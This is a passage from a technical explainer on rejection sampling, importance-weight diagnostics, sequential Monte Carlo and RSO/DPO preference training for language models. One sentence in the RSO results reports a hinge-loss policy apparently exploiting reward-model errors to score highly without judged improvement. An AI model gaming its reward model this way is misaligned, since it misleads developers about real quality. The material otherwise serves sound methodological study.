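This holds even when w_max is unknown. Shin and colleagues prove more generally that the error is no larger than the clipped-threshold bound at the M that minimises that bound. If the weights have no maximum but ρ is finite, the error is still at most 2ρ/(en), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

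No other rule that returns one of n candidates has a better guarantee in terms of w_max alone. Suppose the target puts all its probability on one output, which the proposal produces with probability 1/w_max. That output is missing from the n candidates with probability (1 − 1/w_max)ⁿ, and then no rule can return it.

Uniform Race is never further from the target than SIR with the same number of candidates. In the toy case, with eight candidates, its error is 0.066, compared with 0.103 for SIR. With 64 candidates, the error is about 0.000002 for Uniform Race and 0.015 for SIR. SIR's error shrinks only as 1/n, while Uniform Race's shrinks exponentially once the pool is likely to contain the heaviest outputs.

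An example with two outputs shows where the improvement comes from. The proposal gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and the target gives them 1/4 and 3/4, so their weights are 1/2 and 3/2. With two candidates, a quarter of pools contain only 0s, a quarter contain only 1s, and half contain one of each. Only the mixed pools leave the sampler any choice:

- SIR returns 1 from a mixed pool with probability 3/4. Overall it returns 1 with probability 1/4 + (1/2)(3/4) = 5/8, an error of 1/8.
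- Uniform Race returns 1 from a mixed pool with probability 5/6. Overall it returns 1 with probability 1/4 + (1/2)(5/6) = 2/3, an error of 1/12.

SIR uses exactly the target proportions in mixed pools, but unmixed pools return 0 and 1 equally often, which moves the overall distribution towards the proposal. Uniform Race partly compensates by choosing 1 more often than SIR does from mixed pools. Best-of-two always chooses 1 from a mixed pool and matches the target probability of 3/4 exactly, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. With three candidates, best-of-N returns 1 with probability 7/8, which is too high.

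Uniform Race is closely related to RSO's sampler, which accepts candidates by comparing them with the pool's maximum. Dividing all the weights by the pool's largest weight leaves the race unchanged. The winner then comes from the candidates with uᵢ below their scaled weight, and each of these is equally likely to win. These are the candidates that RSO would accept in its first pass. If RSO kept duplicates and went through the pool in random order, its first accepted output would have the same distribution as Uniform Race's winner. The guarantee doesn't extend to RSO's later outputs, because RSO deletes each accepted candidate before it continues.

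Shin and colleagues also prove that, after any fixed number of candidates, the output of Uniform Race has the same distribution as that of independent Metropolis–Hastings. This older method holds one candidate at a time and replaces it with the next one with probability w(new)/w(current), capped at 1. The two distributions can differ if the stopping point depends on the results.

### The GSM8K experiment

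To measure these errors on real text, Shin and colleagues needed a target whose probabilities they could compute. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate 4,096 answers to each of several grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and treated each problem's answers as the entire reference distribution. An open reward model scored the answers, and the samplers drew their candidates from them.

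Uniform Race had a lower total variation distance than SIR and the pilot-based sampler, even though the pilot-based sampler's δ was chosen in hindsight to give its best result. Uniform Race performed about as well as rejection sampling with the true maximum weight. Results on harder problems from MATH-500 were similar.

Better sampling didn't always produce more correct answers. On one problem at β = 0.15, the samplers differed visibly in total variation distance, but with larger pools their accuracies were all close to the target's. At β = 0.85, the gaps in accuracy followed the sampling errors more closely. Total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event, whereas accuracy depends on just one event, that the final answer is correct. A sampler can therefore return the wrong mixture of correct solutions without affecting accuracy. If the reward model gives wrong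 answers higher rewards, the target can also be less accurate than the reference model, and a better sampler then lowers accuracy.

The design makes sampling easier than it is in ordinary use. Every answer in a collection of 4,096 has a probability of at least 1/4,096, so no weight can exceed 4,096, a limit that doesn't exist for real text.

### Why the number of candidates grows exponentially

Exact rejection sampling needs a number of candidates proportional to w_max, and the standard bounds for SIR and SNIS depend on ρ. Both can greatly overstate how many candidates an estimate needs in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this number is often close to exp(L), where L = KL(π* ‖ q) is the average log-weight under the target.

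Their argument that fewer candidates are not enough starts from the fact that the weights average to 1 under the proposal, so a random candidate has a weight above K with probability at most 1/K. Among n = exp(L − t) candidates, the chance that any has a log-weight above L − t/2 is therefore at most exp(−t/2). But if log-weights under the target cluster around their average L, nearly all of the target's probability lies above that level. SNIS can only reweight the candidates it has, so when none exceeds that level, it puts all its probability on outputs that the target almost never produces. With L = 20 and t = 6, the pool has about 1.2 million candidates, and at least 95% of such pools contain no candidate with a log-weight above 17.

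Conversely, exp(L + t) candidates are enough when t is well above the typical spread of the log-weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that these results are more precise than exp(L) alone, because they bound the error at each distance t from the threshold.

The effect of β is easiest to see if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting moves the average reward up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²), and ρ is exp(σ²/β²):

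| σ/β | exp(KL) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 270,000 | 72 billion |

Only the ratio σ/β matters, so doubling the spread of the rewards increases the number of candidates needed as much as halving β does. At RSO's usual β of 0.5, a pool of 64 is ample by the KL criterion if rewards have a standard deviation of 1, but far too small if they have a standard deviation of 2. With a standard deviation of 2, the target's average reward is four standard deviations above the reference model's, and only about one pool in 500 contains a candidate with a reward that high. No selection rule, including Uniform Race, can pick such a candidate from the other pools.

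*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies the same limit in statistical terms. As the noise in an observation shrinks, the posterior moves away from the prior, and importance sampling succeeds only if the sample size grows faster than ρ. When ρ is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) identifies exp(KL) as the appropriate scale for the sample size.

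Length has a similar effect, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. In the earlier two-word example, where the draft model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each token adds only 0.0204 to the divergence of the reference model from the draft model. With a constant reward, exp(KL) is about 8 for 100 tokens and 700 million for 1,000. The spread of the log-weights makes the figure for 1,000 tokens uncertain by a factor of several hundred either way, but it is still far below ρ (about 5 × 10¹⁷) and w_max (about 8 × 10⁹⁶).

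The exp(KL) rule can fail badly when the log-weights don't cluster. Suppose 10% of the target's probability lies on an output that the reference model produces once in a billion draws, and the tilt changes the other probabilities only slightly. The KL divergence is 1.75, so the rule gives about six candidates. Yet bringing the total variation distance down to 0.05 takes at least 50 million, because the rare output must be among the candidates at least 5% of the time. Block and Polyanskiy's guarantee needs exp(KL/ε) candidates because of examples like this. They matter for alignment because a reward model may give a very high score to something the reference model almost never writes.

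Estimating a rare event's probability to within a given percentage also takes more candidates. For an event's probability, Chatterjee and Diaconis restrict the target to that event and use the restricted target's divergence from the proposal in place of L. For D in the toy case, this gives 20 candidates, the reciprocal of D's reference probability, whereas exp(L) for the whole target is 1.7.

### Changing the proposal as outputs arrive

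All these limits apply to candidates drawn independently from one fixed proposal. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) change the proposal as they sample. Their method adds each high-reward answer to the prompt before drawing the next one, then returns the answer with the highest reward. They treat the language model as a mixture of policies, some better suited to the question than others, so that good answers in the prompt shift the mixture towards the better policies. Under that assumption, they prove that the method needs fewer candidates than independent sampling. However, the method is for finding high rewards, and its outputs don't follow the tilted distribution.

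### Resampling during generation

Another remedy is to select among unfinished outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* illustrates the advantage with a sequence of independent symbols whose reward is the average of their individual rewards. The tilted distribution is then a product of distributions over single symbols, so choosing each symbol from n candidates approximates the same distribution as choosing a complete sequence from n candidates. Choosing among complete sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer, because the probability that every symbol in a sequence is above average falls exponentially with length.

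Rohatgi and colleagues describe the same gap using weights. If the target at most doubles the probability of any next token, the weight of a complete output can still reach 2^H after H tokens. Working token by token avoids the exponential computation, but it relies on an estimate V̂ of the expected future tilt V. This estimate often comes from a process reward model, and its errors build up.

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of n partial outputs, called particles, to limit that damage. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse the standard version, which repeats these steps until the outputs are complete:

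1. Extend each particle by one token, or one block of tokens, from the reference model.
2. Weight it by V̂ after the extension divided by V̂ before.
3. Draw n particles from the weighted population with replacement, so that promising ones tend to multiply and poor ones disappear.

The procedure is SIR applied at every step. Golowich and colleagues prove that it works under two conditions. The target may raise the probability of a next token by at most a factor K. And at every length, the distribution of partial outputs implied by V̂ must be close to the correct one, with a χ² divergence of at most D. The total variation distance from the target is then at most

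H √(K(D + 1)/n).

The number of particles therefore needs to grow at most with the square of the length. With H = 100, K = 2 and a perfect V̂, two million particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Selecting among complete outputs could instead require about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, candidates.

The resampling itself accounts for some of the particles required. Even with a perfect V̂, sequential Monte Carlo needs at least on the order of √H particles, although generating a single output token by token with the same V̂ would be exact. The particles affect one another because each step divides by the population's total weight. Golowich and colleagues remove this dependence by accepting or rejecting each extension separately, so a constant number of particles is enough when V̂ is nearly perfect.

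If V̂ is off by a constant factor, every method that selects particles without looking ahead needs a number of particles that grows with the output length H, at least about as fast as log H / log log H. Rohatgi and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that generates a single output and sometimes deletes the latest token, so that it can use later scores to correct earlier choices. The algorithm takes at least on the order of H² sequential steps, whereas the particles can run in parallel.

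Golowich and colleagues tested their two conditions by giving a small Qwen model one prompt and steering it towards the answers it would give to another. They could compute the correct V in this setup. As the theory predicts, the sampling error rose with the divergence between the two prompts' answers and with the error the researchers introduced into V̂.

They then applied the method to mathematics, with 32 particles and a process reward model as V̂, and returned the final particle with the highest score. The method was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of MATH-500 problems. But when they varied the sharpness of the process reward model's scores on ten of these problems, settings with a larger divergence from the correct V often produced more correct answers, even when the final particle was chosen at random. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions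 more effectively. Sharper scores may also remove some routes to a correct answer, which increases the divergence but does little harm when one correct solution is enough.

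## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

The error bounds for a finite pool depend on the largest importance weight, on ρ, or on the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, and a developer knows none of these. The developer does have a list of candidates with their rewards and unnormalised weights v(y), and most diagnostics summarise that list.

### Effective sample size

The most common summary is the effective sample size,

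ESS = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ ŵᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and approaches 1 when one candidate holds nearly all the weight. For the pool AAAABBCD from the toy case, it is 2.9.

The formula is meant to give the number of direct draws from the target that would be as accurate as the weighted pool. With m direct draws, the variance of an estimated average is Var_π*(f)/m. With n weighted candidates it is about E_π*[w(y)(f(y) − μ)²]/n. Setting the two equal gives

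m = n Var_π*(f) / E_π*[w(y)(f(y) − μ)²].

If w(y) were uncorrelated with (f(y) − μ)² under the target, the denominator would be ρ Var_π*(f), and m would be n/ρ, which is n/(1 + Var_q(w)). Estimating ρ from the pool then gives the ESS formula. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace this argument to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. They find no published version of its last steps, although by their estimate thousands of publications use the formula.

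The assumption about the correlation can be badly wrong. In the toy case, with a pool of n = 100, n/ρ is 38, but the correct m is 144 for estimating the probability of A and 22 for estimating the probability of D. The formula could never give 144, because n/ρ can't exceed n. It also can't fall below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance and is worthless.

Elvira and colleagues also estimated the mean of a normal distribution from a proposal with the same spread but a different mean. The formula overestimated the ESS in every case, and the error grew as the means moved apart. Tilting normally distributed rewards produces the same mismatch. For an estimate of the average reward from a large pool, the formula overestimates the ESS by a factor of 1 + (σ/β)², where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. That factor is five when σ is twice β. When the proposal instead had the right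 mean but too wide a spread, the formula sometimes underestimated the ESS, so a low computed value is a warning but doesn't prove that the estimate is bad.

The formula also uses only the weights, so it doesn't detect repeated candidates. Eight SIR draws from the pool AAAABBCD would contain four or five copies of D on average, but the draws have equal weights, so their ESS is 8. The ESS has to come from the original weights, before any resampling.

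One repair that Elvira and colleagues suggest is to replace v(y) with |f(y)| v(y) in the formula. When we estimate the probability of an output, the formula then gives the number of copies of that output in the pool, which is four for A and one for D. This better reflects how little information the pool has about D, but the formula becomes 0/0 if the pool contains no D.

### The largest weight and the expected acceptances

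D has the largest normalised weight in this pool, 0.544. The reciprocal, 1.84, is the number of candidates that rejection sampling would accept on average if its envelope constant were taken from the pool's maximum. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025), which uses rejection sampling to remove weights, gives the corresponding acceptance rate as Σᵢ vᵢ / (n v_max), which is 0.23 here. The expected number of acceptances never exceeds the ESS.

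Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging importance sampling by a variance estimated from the same draws, because that variance estimate depends on the rare, heavily weighted draws as much as the importance sampling estimate does. They propose requiring the largest normalised weight to be below a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, no pool of fewer than 100 candidates can pass, so RSO's pools of 64 would always fail. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, add that the reciprocal of the largest normalised weight varies a lot from sample to sample, even in large samples.

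### The shape of the tail

Vehtari and colleagues look at how quickly the large weights thin out. They take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Under this distribution, the chance that a weight exceeds the cutoff by more than t is

(1 + kt/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ is now a scale parameter and k describes the shape. A larger k means a heavier tail. At k = 0.5 or above the weights have infinite variance, and at k = 1 or above they don't even have a finite mean. The fitted value, written k̂, is the diagnostic.

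By a rule of thumb, reliable estimates need about 10^(1/(1−k̂)) candidates, which is 100 at k̂ = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Equivalently, for n candidates, k̂ should be below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n). Vehtari and colleagues cap this threshold at 0.7, because beyond that point bias dominates and the usual standard errors become misleading.

True importance weights always have a finite mean. If the reward is bounded and the proposal is the reference model, the weights are bounded too, so in theory their tail isn't heavy. k̂ is still useful, because a bound far above every observed weight has no effect on the sample. Vehtari and colleagues show this with a normal target and a proposal that has the same variance but heavier tails, which keeps the weights bounded. They drew 10,000 samples in up to 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions only a few weights were practically different from zero,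 and k̂ detected the collapse. In 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample. Long texts pose a similar problem, because their weights are products over many tokens.

For alignment, the main weakness of this check is that the pools are small. A pool of 64 leaves 12 weights for the fit and gives a threshold of 0.45. In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) pull the fitted value towards 0.5 by adding the equivalent of ten observations. This steadies the estimate, but in a pool of 64 nearly half of k̂ would come from the prior. A pool of eight leaves one weight, which is too few to fit a curve. Pools of 8 to 64 are very small by the standards of Vehtari and colleagues, who acknowledge that a sample can look thin-tailed when the true tail is heavy, and say they have not seen this in practice "except for very small" samples.

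### Truncating and smoothing large weights

The simplest way to handle a dominant weight is to cap it. Edward Ionides's rule sets the cap at √n times the pool's average weight, which guarantees a finite variance whenever the weights have a finite mean. In the pool AAAABBCD the cap is 13.05, so D's weight falls from 20.09 to 13.05 and its estimated probability from 0.544 to 0.437. This is closer to the true value of 0.293, but only because this pool happens to have too many Ds. Averaged over all pools of eight, the uncapped estimate for D is 0.194, which is already too low, and a cap can only lower it further.

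Pareto smoothing replaces the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest raw weight. The top weights keep some of their spread instead of becoming equal. In simulations with exponential distributions, smoothing always had a smaller error than raw weights. It was slightly worse than truncation in one setting, near k̂ = 0.5, where Ionides's cap is probably ideal. Neither smoothing nor truncation adds outputs to the pool.

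### A clipped sampler that estimates its own error

Rejection sampling with too low a bound also caps the weights, and it is possible to estimate the damage. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, let the user set any cap c on v(y). Accepted outputs then follow

π_c(y|x) = q(y|x) min(v(y), c) / Z_c,

where Z_c is the average of min(v(y), c) under the proposal. The acceptance rate is Z_c/c. The total variation distance from the target is at most the target's probability of an output with v(y) above c, so it goes to zero as c grows, provided the proposal can produce everything the target can.

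A developer can estimate the distance from a pool by computing the normalised weights twice, once from the raw weights and once from the capped ones, and taking half the sum of the absolute differences. Repeating this for many values of c gives a curve of accuracy against acceptance rate, from which the developer can choose a point. Eikema and colleagues count this as an advantage over Metropolis–Hastings methods, which come with no comparable estimate.

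The first test used Poisson distributions with mean 11 for the target and mean 10 for the proposal. The weights have no upper bound, so exact rejection sampling is impossible, yet the estimated distance from the target fell below 0.0001 at an acceptance rate of 0.25. Each estimate used ten million samples. Later tests applied the method to GPT-2 for tasks such as generating text that mentions Wikileaks, or generating biographies of scientists of whom half are women. There too, accepting a smaller share of samples could lower the estimated distance.

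### The running estimate of Z and agreement between pools

A plot of Ẑ, the pool's estimate of Z(x), against the number of candidates in the pool should level off. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if the log-weights cluster under the target and the pool is much smaller than exp(KL), Ẑ is very probably far below Z(x). Ẑ is still unbiased, but only because a few pools give estimates far above Z(x). In the toy case, two in three pools of eight candidates lack D, and the estimates from those pools average 2.55, while the true value is 3.43.

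A sudden jump in the running estimate means that one new candidate outweighs much of what came before. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry plotted a hundred such runs for two ordinary exponential distributions, and big jumps still occurred after 100,000 draws. Jumps don't prove that the final value is wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis began their work after Donald Knuth used importance sampling to count the self-avoiding paths across a 10 × 10 grid. His running estimate fluctuated hugely, but a later exact count showed that his final estimate of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ was surprisingly accurate.

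A level curve is weaker evidence than a jump because Ẑ can level off at the wrong value. In the earlier example, one output holds 10% of the target's probability, but the reference model produces it once in a billion draws. Ẑ would settle at 0.9 Z and stay there for millions of candidates.

Drawing several independent pools and comparing their estimates has the same weakness. Simulation software often automates the comparison with a statistic called R-hat, which compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. Brown (2026) proves in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* that inaccurate runs of independent Metropolis–Hastings, an older method related to Uniform Race, can pass such diagnostics. The argument behind his lower bound on the error also applies to weighted pools. If a set of outputs has probability g under the proposal,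 n candidates all miss it with probability (1 − g)ⁿ, and the estimate of its target probability is then zero. For D and pools of eight, this alone makes the average error at least 0.293 × 0.663, or 0.194.

Two pools of eight both lack D 44% of the time, and four pools all lack it 19% of the time. In those cases, every pool gives the same estimate of D's probability, which is zero. Agreement between pools is therefore much less informative than disagreement.

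### Two pools of eight

The reference model could easily have produced the pool AAAABBBC instead of AAAABBCD. AAAABBBC has no D, which accounts for 29% of the target distribution.

| | AAAABBCD | AAAABBBC |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Largest normalised weight | 0.544 | 0.378 |
| Expected acceptances, using the pool's own maximum | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Estimated distance from the target if weights are capped at C's | 0.239 | 0 |
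| Actual distance of the weighted pool from the target | 0.251 | 0.293 |

The second pool is slightly worse, even though it looks better on every diagnostic. Its estimated clipping error of zero is especially misleading, because capping at C's weight puts the sampler at an actual distance of 0.161.

Suppose the ninth candidate added to the second pool is a D. The weighted pool's distance from the target falls from 0.293 to 0.214, so the pool has improved. But the ESS drops from 4.7 to 3.2 and Ẑ jumps from 2.44 to 4.40, so anyone watching these diagnostics would conclude that something had gone wrong.

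We can make the example as extreme as we like. Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, β = 0.1, and the reference model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts. The target then gives correct answers a probability of 96%, but 94% of pools of 64 contain only wrong answers. The weights in each of those pools are equal, so the ESS is at its maximum of 64, Ẑ is flat, and the pools agree exactly with each other.

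No diagnostic computed only from the pool can detect outputs that the pool lacks. For example, raising D's reward from 3 to 30 would move nearly all of the target's probability to D but leave every diagnostic for the pool AAAABBBC unchanged.

### Checks that partly help

Information from outside the pool helps, and a known upper bound on the reward is the easiest kind to get. With the true maximum of 3, the expected number of acceptances stays at 1.8 for AAAABBCD and drops from 2.6 to 0.97 for AAAABBBC, so the two pools are now in the right order. For the 64 wrong answers, it drops from 64 to 0.003. The stopping rule of Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues relies on such a bound. However, the bound can cause false alarms. If no answer to a prompt could score above 0.5, the expected number of acceptances would be tiny however good the pool was.

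A larger pool puts a tighter limit on how common a missing output can be under the reference model. If none of n candidates exceeds some fixed reward, then with 95% confidence the reference model exceeds it with probability below about 3/n, which is just under 5% for 64 candidates. This doesn't limit how much of the target distribution lies above that reward, and in the checker example nearly all of it does.

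A second proposal can reach outputs that the first one rarely produces. If another model writes D half the time, eight draws from it miss D with probability 0.004. The mean of v(y) is Z(x) under any proposal that covers the target, so if two proposals give clearly different values of Ẑ, at least one pool is missing something. The second proposal can be adapted from the first model. For the Wikileaks task, Eikema and colleagues also drew candidates from GPT-2 with various prompts about Wikileaks, and from a fine-tuned version. Two proposals can still miss the same outputs, particularly if one was trained from the other.

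### What to report and what to change

Each prompt has its own target, so each needs its own diagnostics. A useful record for a prompt would contain:

- the proposal with its decoding settings, β, and the numbers of candidates and of distinct outputs;
- the highest reward in the pool, and the highest possible reward if anyone knows it;
- log Ẑ, the ESS and the largest normalised weight, all from raw weights;
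- the expected number of acceptances under the known bound, and k̂ if the pool has at least a few hundred candidates.

Averaging the ESS over prompts hides failures. If half the prompts have an ESS of 64 and half have an ESS of 1, the average is 32.5, which describes none of them. Even prompts with an ESS of 64 may have only wrong answers, because with a checker the weights are equal whether every answer is right or every answer is wrong. It is better to report the ESS for the worst tenth of prompts and the share of prompts on which one candidate holds more than half the weight, alongside the rewards.

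When the diagnostics are poor, every available remedy exchanges one error for another:

| Remedy | What improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger β | Weights become more even | The target itself moves towards the reference model |
| More candidates | Variance, bias and the chance of missing an output all fall | Computation, which can grow exponentially as β falls |
| A better proposal | High-reward outputs appear more often | Extra probability calculations, and uneven weights on long texts if the match is poor |
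| Truncated weights | Single candidates dominate less | Bias towards the proposal |
| Pareto-smoothed weights | The same, usually with less bias | A pool large enough to fit the tail |

Some of these remedies improve the diagnostics without improving the pool of candidates. Doubling β to 2 raises the ESS of AAAABBCD from 2.9 to 5.7, but also lowers D's target probability from 0.293 to 0.138. Ionides's cap raises the ESS to 3.7 with the same eight candidates. Only more candidates or a different proposal can add an output missing from the pool.

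## RSO: training on pairs of accepted outputs

Sampling from the tilted distribution at inference time means generating and scoring many candidates for each answer. RSO does this work once, in advance, and uses the accepted outputs to train a new model. It pairs them, labels the better output in each pair, and trains the model to make that output more likely relative to the other.

### From human comparisons to training pairs

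RSO starts with a reference model, a set of prompts and a set of human comparisons. Liu and colleagues first train a network on the comparisons to read a prompt and two answers, marked A and B, and output the letter of the preferred one. The probability it gives A is the ρ from which RSO computes its rewards. They randomise the order of the answers so that the network can't learn to favour a position. On held-out comparisons, the network agrees with the human choice 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

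Each prompt then goes through five steps:

1. Draw 64 candidates from the reference model.
2. Score each candidate against a baseline answer.
3. Accept eight candidates with the rejection sampler.
4. Split the eight into four pairs, and use the network to compare the two answers in each pair.
5. Train the new model on the labelled pairs.

Step 4 compares the two answers directly instead of subtracting their rewards from step 2. Direct comparison and subtraction can disagree if the network's comparisons are inconsistent. Each prompt takes 64 generations and about 67 comparisons. The human comparisons affect the new model only through the network.

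### The logistic and hinge losses

The main loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/p(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels from reward differences, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the log-ratios log(π*/p). DPO puts the trained model π in place of π* and fits a logistic regression to the labels. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

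−log σ(γΔ), with Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/p(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/p(y_l|x)],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

DPO sets γ equal to β. RSO separates them, with β = 0.5 in the sampler and γ = 0.05 in the loss. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities and training reached the minimum of the loss, the trained model would be the tilted distribution at temperature γ, rather than at the sampler's β. In the toy case, the sampler's target returns D with probability 0.649, while the trained model would return D almost every time. If the label always goes to the answer the network scores higher, the loss has no minimum, because widening the margin between the two answers always lowers it.

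Liu and colleagues tried γ = 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 gave the highest win rate. The consistent choice, γ = β = 0.5, did worse. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, so training probably stopped well short of any minimum of the loss. In practice, γ seems to act more as an optimiser setting than as the temperature of a target distribution.

SLiC, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration, uses a hinge loss instead:

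max(0, 1 − γ[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]).

The loss is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by 1/γ, which is 20 at γ = 0.05. The original SLiC also has a term that keeps the model close to given reference texts, but Liu and colleagues dropped it because it brought no significant gain. They also added a version called hinge-norm, which replaces the difference in log-probabilities with Δ.

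Training with a hinge loss can't recover the tilted distribution, even with unlimited data. For a single pair, the lead that minimises the expected loss is 1/γ whether the better answer wins 55% or 95% of comparisons, so it doesn't depend on the size of the reward difference.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

The 2023 experiments used a T5-large policy with 770 million parameters and a T5-XXL reward model with 11 billion, both small by current standards. The tasks were summarising forum posts from the Reddit TL;DR dataset and answering users in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs: the human comparisons (training on these with a logistic loss is ordinary DPO), eight plain samples from the reference model, and eight accepted samples. The reward model labelled the pairs drawn from the plain and accepted samples.

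A larger language model, PaLM 2-L, judged the trained models' outputs against the datasets' own answers. In a separate test, human raters saw one output from each of the three systems and picked the best, or none. With the logistic loss, the results were:

| Source of pairs | Judge's win rate, TL;DR | Judge's win rate, dialogue | Picked by raters, TL;DR | Picked by raters, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
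| Human comparisons | 67.72 | 24.01 | 21% | 15% |
| Reference-model samples | 69.02 | 39.56 | 10% | 22% |
| Accepted samples | 71.86 | 40.98 | 48% | 31% |

On dialogue, replacing the human pairs with model samples adds 15.6 points, nearly all of the improvement, while acceptance adds only 1.4. On TL;DR, the replacement adds 1.3 points and acceptance adds 2.8. The replacement changes several things at once, since the sampled pairs use different prompts, there are four pairs per prompt, and one network labels them instead of many people.

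The raters favoured accepted samples more clearly than the judge did. But choosing one of three can exaggerate small differences. On a five-point quality scale, accepted samples averaged 4.02 on TL;DR, against 3.84 and 3.74 for the other two. The raters also liked the plain samples least on TL;DR, where the judge had ranked them second.

With an 11-billion-parameter policy, acceptance added 0.35 points on TL;DR and 3.5 on dialogue, whereas the small policy gained more on TL;DR. Acceptance also helped when Liu and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, where the judge's win rates were 37.36, 38.63 and 39.71. The effect is therefore consistently positive, but its size is hard to predict.

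Hinge-norm did almost as well as the logistic loss, reaching 70.84 on TL;DR with accepted samples. The plain hinge loss scored best on both the reward model used in training and a second "gold" reward model, but only 69.26 with the judge. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. The gold model was trained on the same human comparisons, which may be why it also scored these outputs highly.

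They also varied β in the sampler, with γ fixed at 0.05. The value 0.5 gave the highest win rate under the reward model, out of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Even by this measure, taking the top eight of 64 (β = 0) was worse than random acceptance at β = 0.5. One possible reason is that the top eight have such similar rewards that the labels on their pairs are close to coin tosses. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the top eighth has less than half the spread of the whole, while exact tilting leaves the spread unchanged.

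### All 64 candidates in a tournament

Accepted samples have an advantage that has nothing to do with the acceptance rule, because the sampler chooses from 64 candidates and the plain method has only eight. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control that trains on all 64. They also tried a tournament, in which the winners of the first round meet each other in a second round, and so on until one is left. A tournament among n outputs produces n − 1 pairs. On TL;DR with the logistic loss, they found:

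| Outputs | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Reward model's win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plain | First round only | 4 | 88.63 | 68.51 |
| 8 plain | Tournament | 7 | 90.69 | 68.57 |
| 64 plain | First round only | 32 | 88.91 | 68.84 |
| 64 plain | Tournament | 63 | 91.14 | 71.08 |
| 8 accepted | First round only | 4 | 92.37 | 71.86 |
| 8 accepted | Tournament | 7 | 93.35 | 71.69 |

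The 64-candidate tournament recovers about three quarters of the judge's gain without any acceptance rule. Adding candidates alone has almost no effect, as the third row shows. The gain seems to come from comparing good outputs with other good outputs. Each finalist in a tournament of 64 has already won its half of the draw, and rejection sampling finds similarly good outputs more directly.

The remaining gap of 0.78 points is too small to support a firm conclusion. The first row appears to be the same system that scored 69.02 in the main comparison, since the reward model's win rate is identical. If so, the judge's figures can differ by half a point for one system. Even if the judge scored all 6,000 posts in the test split, each win rate would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The human raters didn't see the tournament version.

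RSO does keep a practical advantage, because it gets there with four training pairs per prompt instead of 63.

### Does the likelihood need pairs from the target?

Liu and colleagues justify using accepted outputs by arguing that a maximum likelihood estimate of the target requires preference pairs drawn from the target, which DPO doesn't have. This would be right if the model were learning from the outputs themselves, as in ordinary density estimation. But DPO's likelihood is the probability of the labels given the pairs, so the source of the pairs doesn't matter if the model can match the true preference probabilities.

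To see why, let m(y₁,y₂) be the frequency of a pair in the data, P the true probability that y₁ wins, and h(y) = β log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)], the reward that the trained model implies. With unlimited data, the loss is

−Σ m(y₁,y₂) [P log σ(h(y₁) − h(y₂)) + (1 − P) log σ(h(y₂) − h(y₁))].

Each bracket is smallest when h(y₁) − h(y₂) equals r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). The tilted distribution achieves this for every pair, so it minimises the sum whatever the frequencies are. Similarly, a regression of disease on age doesn't require a sample with the same age distribution as the population. Liu and colleagues note that the preference equation doesn't depend on the distribution of the two answers.

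Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state this result and note that the loss does not constrain the probabilities of outputs that never appear in a pair. If the toy data compared only A, B and C, the loss would fix the proportions among those three but would not determine D's probability. The pairs must also be linked by shared outputs. Comparing A with B and C with D would fix the ratio within each pair, but not how the total probability divides between the two pairs.

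### Finite data

With limited data, it matters how often each pair is sampled, because rare pairs give noisy estimates. In the toy case, C and D together hold 62% of the target's probability, so their ratio is worth estimating well. Two draws from the target give one C and one D 19% of the time, compared with 1.5% for two draws from the reference model.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a similar explanation for RSO's success. They prove that the trained model's shortfall on the objective J is at most the average of

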